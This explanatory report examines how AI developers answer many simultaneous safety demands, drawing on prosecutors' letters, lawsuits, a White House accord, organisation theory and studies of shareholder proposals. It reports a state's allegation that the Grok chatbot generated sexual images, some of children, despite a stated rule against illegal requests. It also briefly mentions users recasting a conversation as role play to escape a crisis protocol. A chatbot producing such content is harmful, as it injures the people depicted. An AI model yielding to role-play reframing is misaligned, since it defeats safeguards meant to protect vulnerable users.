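# How AI developers respond when regulators, users and investors demand safety measures at the same time

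## Who makes safety demands on AI developers, and what counts as a response?

AI developers are companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments, customers, investors, campaign groups and the companies' own employees ask them to add, keep or provide evidence of safety measures. Several of these demands often arrive in the same week, so a developer has to decide which to meet, how fully, and in what order. Organisation theorists and economists have studied such choices in other industries for decades.

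On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors sent safety demands to ten companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. They signed as Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition chaired by Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg and Columbus City Attorney Zach Klein. According to an Associated Press report that WSOC-TV ran, the prosecutors want five safeguards. Chatbots should refuse to help anyone modify a firearm illegally, buy one without a background check or build an untraceable one. If a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis protocol and stay in it, even if the user recasts the conversation as role play. People should review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. The companies should also publish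 their firearms policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs.

A demand involves someone asking for something, with some leverage, a deadline and a way to check the response. The prosecutors were specific about what they wanted, but much less so about leverage and dates. Although they bring criminal cases, in these letters they asked for meetings and offered to work with the companies. Press accounts mention no deadline or penalty. By contrast, when 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies in December 2025, they asked for safety testing, recall procedures and consumer warnings, and wanted replies by 16 January 2026, as the Mercer Times' *AG Platkin leads coalition urging tech firms to curb harmful AI chatbot* reported. They also warned that companies without adequate additional safeguards "may violate our respective laws", as quoted by Inside Investigator.

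People who demand safety measures most easily neglect checking what the developer did in response. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to convert a pistol, or try to talk it out of a crisis protocol, and anyone can look for a policy page. Outsiders can't check human review in the same way, because only the company knows which conversations its staff read and which threats they let pass. The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, which killed eight people, showed how much can depend on that hidden judgement. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier, but its reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" and the company did not alert the police.

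### What each kind of demander can withhold or impose

*Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure* (Bams, van der Kroft and Maas, 2026), a study of listed American companies, treats pressure as an attempt to change the costs and benefits of a manager's options. On that view, a group's leverage is its ability to raise a company's costs or reduce its revenue, and the groups that make demands differ greatly in the leverage they have.

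Regulators and law officers can legally compel developers to respond. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave to the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University. State prosecutors issued subpoenas about the company's handling of users' threats, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, wrote to the company about children and teenagers after meeting its lawyers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Legislators have less immediate power. Kingdollar's *NC members of Congress call on Google, OpenAI to address chatbot involvement* (2026) reported that Representatives Valerie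 Foushee and Deborah Ross and dozens of their Democratic colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2026 about chatbots and mass shootings. Companies don't have to obey such a letter, but it carries weight because laws and hearings might follow.

Users can apply pressure by leaving, but one cancelled subscription has little effect on a large developer. Ordinary users have influence when many of them leave or when their complaints reach a reporter or a lawyer. Business customers have more influence because a company that buys at scale can ask for test results before it signs and write conditions into the contract.

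Investors can refuse new money or vote against directors, and in the United States even small shareholders of a public company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* traces the federal rule behind this to 1942. Bams and colleagues put the minimum holding at $2,000 in company stock, which is low enough for campaigners to use the rule as well as financiers. Individuals, labour unions, religious organisations and special-interest groups file many of the proposals. Proposals from people without a major stake won 26.3% support on average, about the same as the 25.5% for those from institutional investors. Both figures fall well short of a majority, so a proposal works mostly as a public signal to management. The rule applies to Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, but investors in a privately held developer have to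 rely on board seats, contract terms and the next funding round.

Employees can refuse work, resign or warn their managers, and a warning can later become part of a lawsuit even if managers don't act on it. New Mexico sued xAI and its owner Elon Musk on 1 December 2026 over sexual images, some of them of children, that the state alleges the company's chatbot Grok generated. According to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company went ahead despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users.

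Campaign groups hold the least direct power. They cannot issue fines and rarely buy enough to have influence as customers, so they rely on publicity and on recruiting more powerful groups to press their demands. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence is unusual because its members hold public office but have chosen to use campaign methods. The coalition's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) announced an earlier letter of the same type, sent in June, which asked the 3D-printer makers Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge for technical blocks on printing gun parts.

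### Binding and voluntary demands

A demand is binding when a law or a court backs it; otherwise, the developer's compliance is voluntary. The Florida subpoenas are binding. New Mexico has sued, asking a judge to make its demand binding. The state seeks a permanent injunction, the surrender of profits and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. Compliance with the prosecutors' letters is entirely voluntary.

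Two federal demands made on 3 December are harder to classify. White House officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates under the administration's September 2026 accord on AI. The accord is voluntary, but the companies accepted firm deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have until 31 December to set up an in-house team and engage an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and until 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control. The Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use advanced AI. The memo "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026), but prosecutors will consider how well a company's leaders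 understand and control AI risks when they decide whether to bring charges. The memo also cites the White House accord, so prosecutors may ask a company that signed it what it has done to comply.

Developers also face some pressure for fewer restrictions. New Mexico alleges that xAI marketed Grok's ability to make "spicy" content that rival models prohibit, which suggests that some users want it. Governments also push in both directions. When the 42 attorneys general demanded more safeguards, President Trump was moving to curb state rules on AI, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *CT's Tong joins 41 AGs seeking AI safeguards*.

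### Substantive, compliance-oriented and symbolic responses

Bams and colleagues distinguish three kinds of corporate response to social and environmental demands. In a substantive response, the company makes a costly change that alters the outcome the demand was about. In a symbolic response, the company expresses concern through a policy, a statement or a new committee, but no change in the outcome has been shown. A compliance-oriented response falls between the two, with the company doing roughly what others require of it, with moderate results and moderate publicity. The researchers classified companies using 156 indicators, which cover policies and targets as well as actual outcomes and controversies. In the energy sector, they class Quanta Services, which provides infrastructure for renewable energy, as substantive; Occidental Petroleum, which produces oil and gas while investing in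 carbon capture, as compliance-oriented; and Chevron as symbolic.

OpenAI's new rule on police referrals is arguably a substantive response. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company told Canadian officials that it would have referred the killer's account to the police under its revised criteria. In April it said that trained staff review potential threats to others and can refer cases of imminent, credible danger, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. This review takes staff time, and the new rule would have changed the decision in at least one known case, which is a better test than most policies get. The evidence, however, is OpenAI's own account. The New York prosecutors also complained in December that the company has no mandatory policy of alerting the police, and the wording "can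 refer" leaves reviewers a lot of discretion.

The White House accord encourages compliance-oriented responses. A signatory meets its commitments if it hires its auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee by the end of January, even if it does nothing else. Whether these steps make its models safer depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine.

Musk's answer in January 2026 to the accusations about Grok is an example of a symbolic response. He said that he knew of no naked images of minors that the chatbot had made, and maintained that it is programmed to obey local laws and refuse illegal requests. Taken alone, his answer is an assurance that doesn't show any change. Such assurances count for little under the Justice Department's memo, which states that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves prove that a compliance programme works.

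Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between formal policy and actual practice. The usual explanation is that outsiders can read a policy far more easily than they can watch daily work, so a company can win approval with the policy and save money by not carrying it out. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who wrote the policy may believe in it while another department, with other targets, ignores it. If New Mexico proves its claims, Grok would be a clear case, because it kept fulfilling illegal requests despite a stated rule against them while the company failed to enforce its age checks. A gap that the company finds and closes is not decoupling. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI discovered that the killer had opened a second account despite the ban, and said that it was strengthening its detection of such evasion. That was a failure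 of enforcement, and it would become decoupling only if OpenAI kept the ban on paper and let evasion continue.

### Oliver's five responses

The division into substantive, compliance-oriented and symbolic grades the result. Christine Oliver, a management scholar, had earlier sorted what the organisation is trying to do. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) she listed five responses to outside pressure, from the most passive to the most resistant:

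- Acquiesce: do as the demander asks, out of habit, by copying others or by deliberate choice.
- Compromise: meet part of the demand, or bargain over it. A developer that lets its staff refer threats but accepts no duty to do so has met a demand for mandatory referral halfway.
- Avoid: escape the demand without refusing it, by hiding non-compliance behind paperwork, keeping inspectors at a distance or leaving the activity that the rule covers. Decoupling belongs here.
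- Defy: reject the demand openly, ignore it or attack its basis.
- Manipulate: change the demand or the demander, for instance by lobbying to rewrite a bill or by bringing a critic onto an advisory board.

A company can respond in two of these ways to the same party. In Florida, OpenAI acquiesced in the inquiry by cooperating with investigators, while defying the accusation by telling the press that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as the Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Allegedly Aiding FSU Shooter* reported.

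According to the blog post *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), Oliver also predicted that organisations are more likely to acquiesce when the law compels them or when they depend on whoever is making the demand, and more likely to resist when many parties have conflicting expectations of them. She expected organisations to comply with voluntary norms too, once enough others had adopted them. The blogger doubts this, arguing that an organisation meets less pushback for ignoring a voluntary norm. The accord will be a small test of this disagreement, because six large companies have accepted its dates with no legal obligation to meet them.

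### Number, heterogeneity and conflict

"Many demands" can mean three things. The first is the number of demands. The second is heterogeneity, which is how widely the demands are spread over different issues or kinds of demander. Bams and colleagues give the example of two stakeholders making demands of a firm. If one asks for lower emissions and the other for better labour practices, the firm has to work on two problems. If both ask for lower emissions, the total pressure is roughly the same, but the firm has only one problem to work on. They measure the spread with a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of demands in each category. One minus the index is zero when all demands fall in a single category, and it rises towards one as they spread out.

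OpenAI received demands from Florida's attorney general in April 2026, members of Congress in June and the prosecutors' coalition in December. All three concerned chatbots and shootings, so their issue heterogeneity is zero. The demands on Musk's companies covered more issues. Between 1 and 3 December, New Mexico sued xAI over sexual images, the prosecutors wrote to X about guns, the White House set dates for SpaceX's internal controls, and the Justice Department described the compliance programmes it wants to see. If the last two count as one issue, the shares are a quarter, a quarter and a half, which gives an index of 0.375 and a heterogeneity of 0.625. Heterogeneity by demander is 0.75 if the four offices are counted separately and zero if they are grouped as "government".

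Third, demands can conflict, meaning that a company cannot meet one without failing another. The index does not detect this. The four demands on Musk's companies compete for staff and attention, but the companies could meet all four with enough of both. However many staff a company has, it cannot satisfy both the prosecutors who want people to read high-risk conversations and a user who wants nobody to read theirs. Similarly, xAI cannot satisfy both New Mexico and any user who wants the images that the state is suing to stop. Sorting by issue puts those last two demands in one category, so they score a heterogeneity of zero.

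## Why might many demands at once weaken the response to each?

When a developer faces many safety demands at once, each may get a weaker response than it would have got alone, an effect known as dilution. Organisation theorists and economists offer four explanations: the company may run short of staff and money, its managers may run short of attention, some demands may contradict others, and demanders who act separately may weaken one another's incentives. Researchers developed all four for organisations in general, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. The cause matters because hiring can fix a staff shortage but can't resolve contradictory demands.

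### Limited staff and money

Bams and colleagues note that a company has finite resources and specialised skills. A substantive response to one issue takes capital, managers' time and some reorganisation, which leaves less for other issues. When many demands arrive at once, managers often favour the ones that suit the company's existing skills. For an AI developer, those are probably the demands it can meet by changing the model. Its engineers can use their everyday methods to train a chatbot to refuse questions about converting a pistol, but few of them have ever had to judge which users are about to hurt somebody, or when to call the police.

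Bams and colleagues argue that a company under pressure on many issues has to respond to each, because silence becomes damaging. If it lacks the resources to respond substantively to all of them, it puts less effort into each or turns to symbolic and compliance-oriented responses, even on issues it would have addressed substantively if they had been raised alone.

Suppose a safety team has 100 staff-weeks before a set of deadlines (all figures here are invented). It must answer each demand with either a substantive response, which takes 30 staff-weeks, or a public statement, which takes 5. The team gives as many substantive responses as it can.

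| Demands received | Substantive answers | Statements only | Staff-weeks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| 13 | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

As more demands come in, a team of fixed size meets a smaller share of them. The number of substantive answers also falls, from three to none, because the team has to write statements in reply to the demands it doesn't intend to meet. If the company could ignore those demands, it would give three substantive answers whether it received three demands or twenty. Ten demands take up all the team's time, so when an eleventh arrives, the team has to give up a whole substantive answer to someone else, even though replying to the eleventh with a statement takes only five weeks.

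If the six demands instead form three pairs, and the same work satisfies both demands in a pair, the team can meet all six with ninety staff-weeks of work, where it previously managed two. If each pair counts as one issue, heterogeneity on the concentration index falls only from 0.83 to 0.67, yet the number of demands met triples. The team needs to know how much of the work overlaps, and the index is only a rough guide to that. The demands that OpenAI received about chatbots and shootings in 2026 probably overlap a good deal. A trained team that reviews threats and refers the serious ones to the police would partly answer Florida's attorney general, the members of Congress and the prosecutors' coalition.

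A shortage of resources is a poor explanation for a large AI developer's weak response over a year or two, but a better one over a few weeks. In the example, substantive answers to all twenty demands would take 600 staff-weeks, or about a dozen people for a year, which a company the size of Google could easily pay for. But the signatories of the White House accord had only four weeks from the meeting on 3 December to set up an in-house team and engage an auditor, and nobody can recruit and train many specialists in that time. Smaller developers have fewer resources to spare over any period.

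Even a rich company has to choose what its existing staff work on. In *Willing and Able*, a theoretical model of how organisations respond to social pressure, Durand, Hawn and Ioannou (2017) point out that competition for internal resources and market position can determine whether an organisation responds at all. At an AI developer, the engineers who could build a crisis protocol may be the same ones preparing the next release. If so, the staff-weeks in the example should count only the time left over from that work, which could be much less than the company's headcount suggests.

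Durand and colleagues also allow for inaction, which the worked example ruled out. Whether a company can ignore a demand depends on who makes it. A developer can probably leave a small campaign group's letter unanswered, but it can't ignore a subpoena, so it assigns staff-weeks to binding demands first and leaves the rest for voluntary ones.

### Limited management attention

Only senior managers can delay a launch, give up a profitable feature or agree to tell the police about customers, and they have limited time to consider these decisions. Bams and colleagues draw on the management scholar William Ocasio, whose 1997 work treats managers' attention as a scarce company resource. When several issues need it at once, each gets less than it would alone.

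Many demands at once are unlikely to weaken every response equally. Managers give more attention to issues they see as central to the company's business and to those that match their own views or politics. A developer whose leaders worry about biological weapons might keep working hard on that risk during a month of letters about guns, teenagers and sexual images, and leave its legal department to answer the letters. To outsiders, the company would seem to have responded weakly to everything, even though it had chosen to concentrate on one risk.

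Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) formalize this argument in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*. They study an agent who divides attention among several tasks for a principal, someone who wants results and offers a reward for them. The strain on the agent depends only on the total amount of attention, so every extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other task more taxing. A larger reward for one task therefore draws attention to it and away from the rest.

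Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is that the harder it is to measure performance on one task, the less a principal should reward the other tasks that compete with it for the agent's time. They use the example of schoolteachers paid by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect these teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, because the tests measure basic skills. A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. In their model, the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

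AI safety demands are mixed in the same way, because outsiders can test a chatbot's refusals but not the company's human review. A single group that wanted both would have a reason to press less hard on refusals, so that the company didn't move staff away from review. A group that cares only about refusals has no such reason. If it publishes a ranking of chatbots by refusal rate, it may unintentionally lead the company to take staff off human review, and the group that asked for better review will see no sign of the change.

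Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less attractive. The second way is useful when the task is hard to measure, and it explains why employers restrict outside work for staff whose performance they can't easily judge. An equivalent for AI would be a rule that forbids a launch until reviewers have finished their work. This would take away the gain from rushing the review, so the rule wouldn't need a good measure of the review, though somebody would have to verify that it took place.

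Durand and colleagues' model combines attention and resources. A company's willingness to respond depends on the issue's salience, which is how strongly it resonates with managers and how high they rank it. The company's ability to respond depends on what managers see as the costs and benefits of using resources on the issue. Managers may respond only symbolically to a highly salient issue if they think real change costs more than it brings in, and substantively to one that hardly interests them if the work is cheap or pays for itself. Because both willingness and ability depend on managers' perceptions, a company may also do too much about one issue after overestimating the benefits, and too little about another after underestimating the damage to its reputation.

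The model implies that a campaign needs more than attention. The killings at Tumbler Ridge made police referrals salient for OpenAI, and the company changed its criteria. Full human review of high-risk conversations might be just as salient and still get a symbolic response, because it would cost far more to run. An outsider can't tell from the model how large that cost would have to be, and Durand and colleagues present the model as theory and don't test it on data.

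### Demands that conflict

Extra staff and attention can't reconcile demands that conflict, such as the prosecutors' call for human review of high-risk conversations and some users' wish for privacy. If a developer hires people to review conversations, it pleases the prosecutors but loses some of those users, so a substantive response may bring little net benefit. At least until someone checks what the developer is doing, a vague policy can look better than either choice, because each side may read it in its own favour.

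Oliver uses the term "multiplicity" for many conflicting expectations. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* summarises her argument that multiplicity makes passive acquiescence difficult and pushes organisations towards the other four responses she identifies, which are more resistant. Ten parties who all want the same thing don't give a company this reason to resist, so a large number of demands is weak evidence for Oliver's mechanism unless some of them conflict.

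Oliver considered what a demand contains as well as how much the organisation depends on whoever makes it. She expected organisations to put up more resistance to requirements that clash with their own goals or restrict their freedom to decide. A developer would have all three reasons to resist a demand for human review if it came from a campaign group the developer didn't depend on, would drive users away and would limit the developer's decisions. If a court made the same demand, the developer would be more likely to comply because it depends on the court, and users who objected would have to accept the change.

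*When Worlds Collide* (2010), by Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos, also management scholars, raised a weakness in Oliver's proposition. They argued that her model predicts poorly when demands conflict. It implies some kind of resistance, but gives little indication of which kind or against whom. Her categories also become hard to apply in such cases. A developer that starts reading high-risk conversations acquiesces to the prosecutors and defies its privacy-minded users with the same act, so someone counting responses could record it under either category.

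Pache and Santos also considered whether the parties disagree about goals or only about the means of reaching them, and whether people inside the organisation take up the competing demands. Disagreements over means leave more room for bargaining than conflicts over goals, which concern what the organisation is for. An outside conflict becomes much harder to manage when influential employees support each side. If that conflict is over goals and both camps are powerful, it can paralyse or even split the organisation.

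The dispute about reading conversations is mostly about means. Prosecutors and privacy-minded users presumably both want fewer shootings, and a developer could seek a compromise, such as having software flag a small number of conversations and letting staff read only those. New Mexico and a user who wants sexual images from Grok disagree about goals, and no review process will satisfy both. Internal support for a demand is harder to judge from outside. If xAI's employees did warn the company about the images, as New Mexico alleges, the state's demand had supporters inside xAI, but they lacked the power to change the outcome.

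A milder conflict can also arise when the parties agree on the issue but differ on how far the company should go. OpenAI's staff can refer dangerous users to the police, while New York prosecutors want referral to be mandatory. Bams and colleagues argue that a company in this situation can't tailor its response equally to everyone. Whatever it chooses, some parties remain dissatisfied, so it earns less goodwill and money than the same effort would have earned from a single party. This makes a substantive response less worthwhile, even though nobody has asked the company to do less.

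### Weaker incentives under common agency

Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence one agent. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, works through a standard version of the problem in which incentives weaken as the number of principals grows, even if the agent has plenty of capacity and the tasks don't compete for effort.

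In the model, each demander cares about one measurable result, and the agent chooses how much effort to put into each. Demanders see only the result, which is effort plus random noise. Each pays the agent a fixed fee plus an amount that rises linearly with the results. The agent dislikes both effort and risk, and will refuse to take part if the combined terms are too poor.

Three quantities determine the strength of the incentives: the agent's risk aversion r, the cost of effort c, and the variance of the noise s². If the demanders sit down together and agree on a joint scheme, the reward for one unit of a result that is worth 1 to its demander is:

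b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

The strength of the reward, b, is less than 1 because a stronger reward exposes the agent to more luck, and the demanders have to compensate the agent for the extra risk. With r·c·s² = 0.5, b is 0.67. It stays the same however many demanders take part in the joint scheme, and the agent's effort on each task is b/c.

When the parties making demands act separately, each rewards the agent for the result it wants and slightly penalizes the results the others want. The penalty reduces the agent's effort on the other tasks, which makes the whole package less burdensome, so the agent will accept a smaller fixed fee. It also insures the agent by cancelling part of the luck in the other parties' rewards. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the penalties disappear.

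In equilibrium, every demander, including the one who wants the result, holds back r·c·s² times the total reward b. With n demanders that gives b = 1 − n·r·c·s²·b, and solving for b gives:

b = 1/(1 + n·r·c·s²)

The lecture notes derive this for two demanders and state that n replaces the two when there are more. With r·c·s² at 0.5, incentive strength is 0.67 for one demander, 0.40 for three and 0.25 for six. As the number grows, each demander offers the agent more for its own result, but the penalties from the others more than offset the increase. With three demanders, each offers 0.80 and the other two each subtract 0.20, leaving 0.40. With six, each offers 0.875 and the other five each subtract 0.125, leaving 0.25.

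This model fits AI developers badly in several respects, and the penalties are the most doubtful part. Nothing suggests that prosecutors who want gun safeguards would punish a developer for protecting children. The notes show that if demanders can't observe one another's results, or can't attach conditions to them, incentive strength returns to its joint level of 0.67. The same should hold if they don't want to attach such conditions. The formula may therefore predict a dilution that doesn't happen when safety demands differ without conflicting. It is more relevant when one demander penalises what another wants, as when users cancel their subscriptions because staff read their conversations, although those users act out of dislike rather than to save on a fee.

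The model's fee is also a problem, because not every party that makes demands pays one. Investors and business customers pay developers and can adjust what they pay, but Florida's attorney general doesn't pay them. OpenAI also can't turn down a subpoena the way an agent in the model can turn down a contract. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) makes a related distinction between principals who have a constitutional power to impose incentives and those who have to bargain for influence, such as donors to a politician's campaign. It leaves the second group out of its analysis, and many of the parties that make safety demands on AI developers belong to that group.

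The remaining assumptions fit some cases better than others. The model's rewards and penalties rise steadily with results. The $5,000 that New Mexico seeks for each wilful violation comes close to a steadily rising penalty, but an injunction is all or nothing. A company whose shareholders spread their money over many investments may care little about risk, and if it is indifferent to risk (r is zero), the formula gives full-strength incentives for any number of demanders. Managers who fear a criminal investigation may care about risk a great deal. A developer also has its own reasons to avoid disasters, whereas the agent in the lecture notes exerts no effort without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent, who will do some work for a fixed wage, is more realistic here.

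Even when groups agree on a demand, each may leave the others to enforce it. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (2011) notes that shareholders and other stakeholders all benefit from managers' work, but each has an incentive to let somebody else bear the cost of motivating them. Similarly, testing a chatbot thoroughly or taking its developer to court takes money and time, and every other party that wanted the same safeguard benefits without contributing. Twenty groups that want human review may together exert less pressure than one group that knows nobody else will act. A joint letter like the one from the 21 prosecutors divides the cost of writing it, but doesn't settle who will pay to check on ten companies afterwards.

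Demanders can also misjudge how hard to push. According to Bams and colleagues, light pressure tends to produce compliance-oriented responses, because deeper change brings the company little in return. Very heavy pressure can produce symbolic responses if full compliance is expensive. At some level in between, substantive change is the company's most profitable option. To find that level, a demander has to study the company and estimate its costs, which is harder when the demander is working on several issues at once. Other demanders add to the difficulty, because each time one succeeds, the company moves people and money, which changes how much pressure the next demand needs. A campaigner who doesn't know about a large customer's private request, for example, will misjudge the pressure needed.

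This argument probably fits AI developers better than the formula does. Much of the pressure on them is private, including contract terms, boardroom conversations and meetings with officials, so no demander sees all of it. The argument also doesn't assume that anyone penalises anyone else's success. Its weak point is the assumption that demanders calculate so carefully. Prosecutors who send the same five requests to ten very different companies are clearly not setting a separate level of pressure for each one.

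### When more demands strengthen the response

All of these mechanisms can also work the other way, so that one demand strengthens the response to another. The lecture notes include a case in which one demander wants two results and the tasks interact. A number, θ, is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome and negative if it makes the other easier. The best incentive strength is 1/(1 + (1 + θ)·r·c·s²). With r·c·s² again at 0.5, it is 0.67 for unrelated tasks, 0.57 if θ is 0.5 and 0.80 if θ is −0.5. When θ is −0.5, a stronger reward for one task also raises effort on the other, by half as much. Good records of flagged conversations might have this effect at an AI developer, because they make it easier both to refer threats to the police and to pass an outside audit.

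How much common agency weakens the response also depends on what the demanders can see. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) studies principals and an agent who have complete information, and its main application is lobbies trying to influence a government. It proves that competing principals can still bring about an efficient action, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. That action may not be the one any particular lobby wanted. The proof suggests that better information about AI developers' safety work could undo part of the damage from uncoordinated demands. Human review of conversations currently falls far short of complete information.

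Regulators, users and investors may still be able to design good checks when they can't see everything a developer does. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which the checks on an agent depend on the results that come in. An agent with several tasks and several disagreeing principals can then come to see the tasks as complementary ways to earn income, and the principals coordinate their incentives. This result holds only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as its wealth grows, which would be difficult to establish for a company. For AI, a regulator might audit a developer's human review more closely when its chatbot fails public tests, which would give the developer a reason to improve both.

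Attention can also grow when several parties raise the same issue. In Durand and colleagues' model, an issue's salience depends partly on the power, legitimacy and urgency of those who raise it. A manager could treat one prosecutor's letter as a local matter, but that is harder when a state attorney general, dozens of members of Congress and a coalition of prosecutors have all asked about chatbots and shootings within eight months. These parties also have different kinds of leverage, since Florida can compel answers and members of Congress can threaten new laws. If the argument about heavy pressure is right, though, further letters will help only as long as the developer has the resources to respond substantively.

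Close ties between companies may have the same effect. Oliver expected organisations to acquiesce more readily when they belong to a densely connected field. The six companies at the White House meeting on 3 December accepted the same deadlines, so any company that delays will stand out. These ties could help the companies meet several demands at once if they copy substantive work from one another, but they can copy a hollow policy just as easily.

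Shared costs are perhaps the most practical reason more demands could produce more safety. A developer that receives one request for an outside audit may decide it isn't worth the expense. If the White House accord, a large customer and a state prosecutor all call for evidence of testing, a single audit might serve all three, cutting the cost per demand to a third. A signatory could show federal prosecutors the auditor's report it commissioned for the White House. The savings depend on what the auditor examines. The gun-violence prosecutors couldn't learn from a report on internal controls whether staff read threats in time, so the developer would have to pay for that work separately.

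## What happened in other industries when demands multiplied?

No published study appears to test dilution on AI developers, so the closest evidence comes from other industries. The most direct test is a February 2026 working paper by Bams and colleagues on how listed American companies responded to shareholders' demands for social and environmental changes. Companies that received a wider mix of demands were less likely to respond substantively the following year. This fits the idea of dilution, although the number of demands may explain the result as well as their variety does.

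### How the researchers measured varied pressure

Bams and colleagues matched two sets of records covering 2003 to 2019. One, from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on voting, lists who filed each shareholder proposal and its subject. The other, from the London Stock Exchange Group, covers companies' policies, targets, results and controversies. The London Stock Exchange Group data covered 5,035 firm-years (one company in one year), but companies received proposals in only a minority of them, and the main analysis uses 785.

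The researchers measured variety as one minus the concentration index. In their own example, a company receives two proposals on labour rights, one on carbon emissions and one on animal welfare:

heterogeneity = 1 − (2² + 1² + 1²)/4² = 1 − 6/16 = 0.625

The December demands on Elon Musk's companies were split in the same shares, so they had the same score. A company with nine proposals on labour rights and one on emissions scores only 0.18, despite having ten proposals. The researchers calculated the index twice for each company each year, once across about 250 subjects and once across nine kinds of filer, such as labour unions, religious organisations and pension funds. The average company received 2.57 proposals and scored 0.30 on both versions.

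The researchers sorted the companies' responses using k-means clustering, which groups similar cases without defining the groups in advance. The algorithm picks a few companies at random as centres, assigns every company to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until no company changes group. The researchers ran it separately in ten industries and settled on three groups, which they named by comparing what companies promised with what they achieved. Policies, targets, reports and activities count towards a symbolic score, while measured results and controversies count towards a substantive one. In workplace safety, for example, a training programme is symbolic and the accident rate is substantive.

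### What they found

Bams and colleagues estimated how a company's chance of being in the substantive group varied with the previous year's heterogeneity. They controlled for the company's earlier substantive score, size, debt, profitability, industry and year, and for some characteristics of its chief executive. Overall, 42.8% of firm-years were substantive. When heterogeneity across issues was one standard deviation higher (0.33 on the index), the chance of being in that group was 7.7 percentage points lower. For heterogeneity across kinds of demander, it was 7.5 points lower. These two figures are reversed in the paper's abstract, but the coefficients in the results support the order given here. On the same estimate, going from a single subject to the mix in the example would lower the chance of a substantive response by about 15 points. Most companies that left the substantive group moved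 to the symbolic one.

Companies also adopted more policies. After a one-standard-deviation rise in heterogeneity, they were more likely to have a policy on each of eight topics. The increase ranged from 3.4 percentage points for health and safety to 12.1 for carbon emissions.

Meanwhile, companies facing more varied issues had more workplace accidents, less satisfied employees and more controversies over consumer complaints. Their chance of a controversy over wages or working conditions rose by 3.6 percentage points, a large increase given the average of 4.8%. Most of these results also held for heterogeneity across demanders, though employee satisfaction showed no clear change. Stock returns were about 1.5 percentage points a year lower after companies faced more varied issues, but the evidence weakened once the researchers adjusted for more sources of risk. Heterogeneity across demanders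 had no clear effect on returns.

### Variety or number?

A company with one proposal always scores zero for issue heterogeneity. With two proposals it can score at most 0.5, with three 0.67 and with ten 0.9. The index therefore tends to rise with the number of proposals, and Bams and colleagues don't control for that number in any of their published regressions. Some of the fall they attribute to variety could come from having more proposals.

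Comparing companies with the same number of proposals, such as four on one subject and four on four subjects, would help separate the effect of more proposals from the effect of more subjects. A simpler check would be to leave out every company that had only one proposal. The paper reports neither. Fame could also explain part of the pattern, because well-known companies probably attract more proposals, publish more policies and get more press coverage when their workers complain. The researchers control for a company's assets, but these are only a rough proxy for fame.

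Bams and colleagues address a different problem, that companies with poor records may attract a wider range of complaints. They use an instrumental variable, something that affects a company's response only by changing how varied the demands are. Their instrument is whether a company received a proposal from a "wave", a campaign in which activists file nearly identical proposals at many companies. Individual activists such as John Chevedden, James McRitchie and Kenneth Steiner regularly lead these campaigns. Because they send standard texts so widely, their choice of targets should depend less on any one company's record. With this method, the estimated fall is 7.7 points for heterogeneity across issues and 12.9 for heterogeneity across demanders.

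This may help with the selection problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of more varied demands from the effect of more demands, because a wave proposal is also one more proposal. Companies that received one scored 0.193 higher on issue heterogeneity and 0.109 higher on demander heterogeneity. Multiplying these differences by the estimated effects per unit of heterogeneity (−0.235 and −0.416) gives about −0.045 both times. So both estimates come from the same result, that companies reached by a wave were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to be in the substantive group a year later. The second estimate is larger only because the same 4.5 points are divided by a smaller difference in heterogeneity. If a wave added exactly one proposal per company, the researchers could equally report the 4.5 points as the effect of one more proposal.

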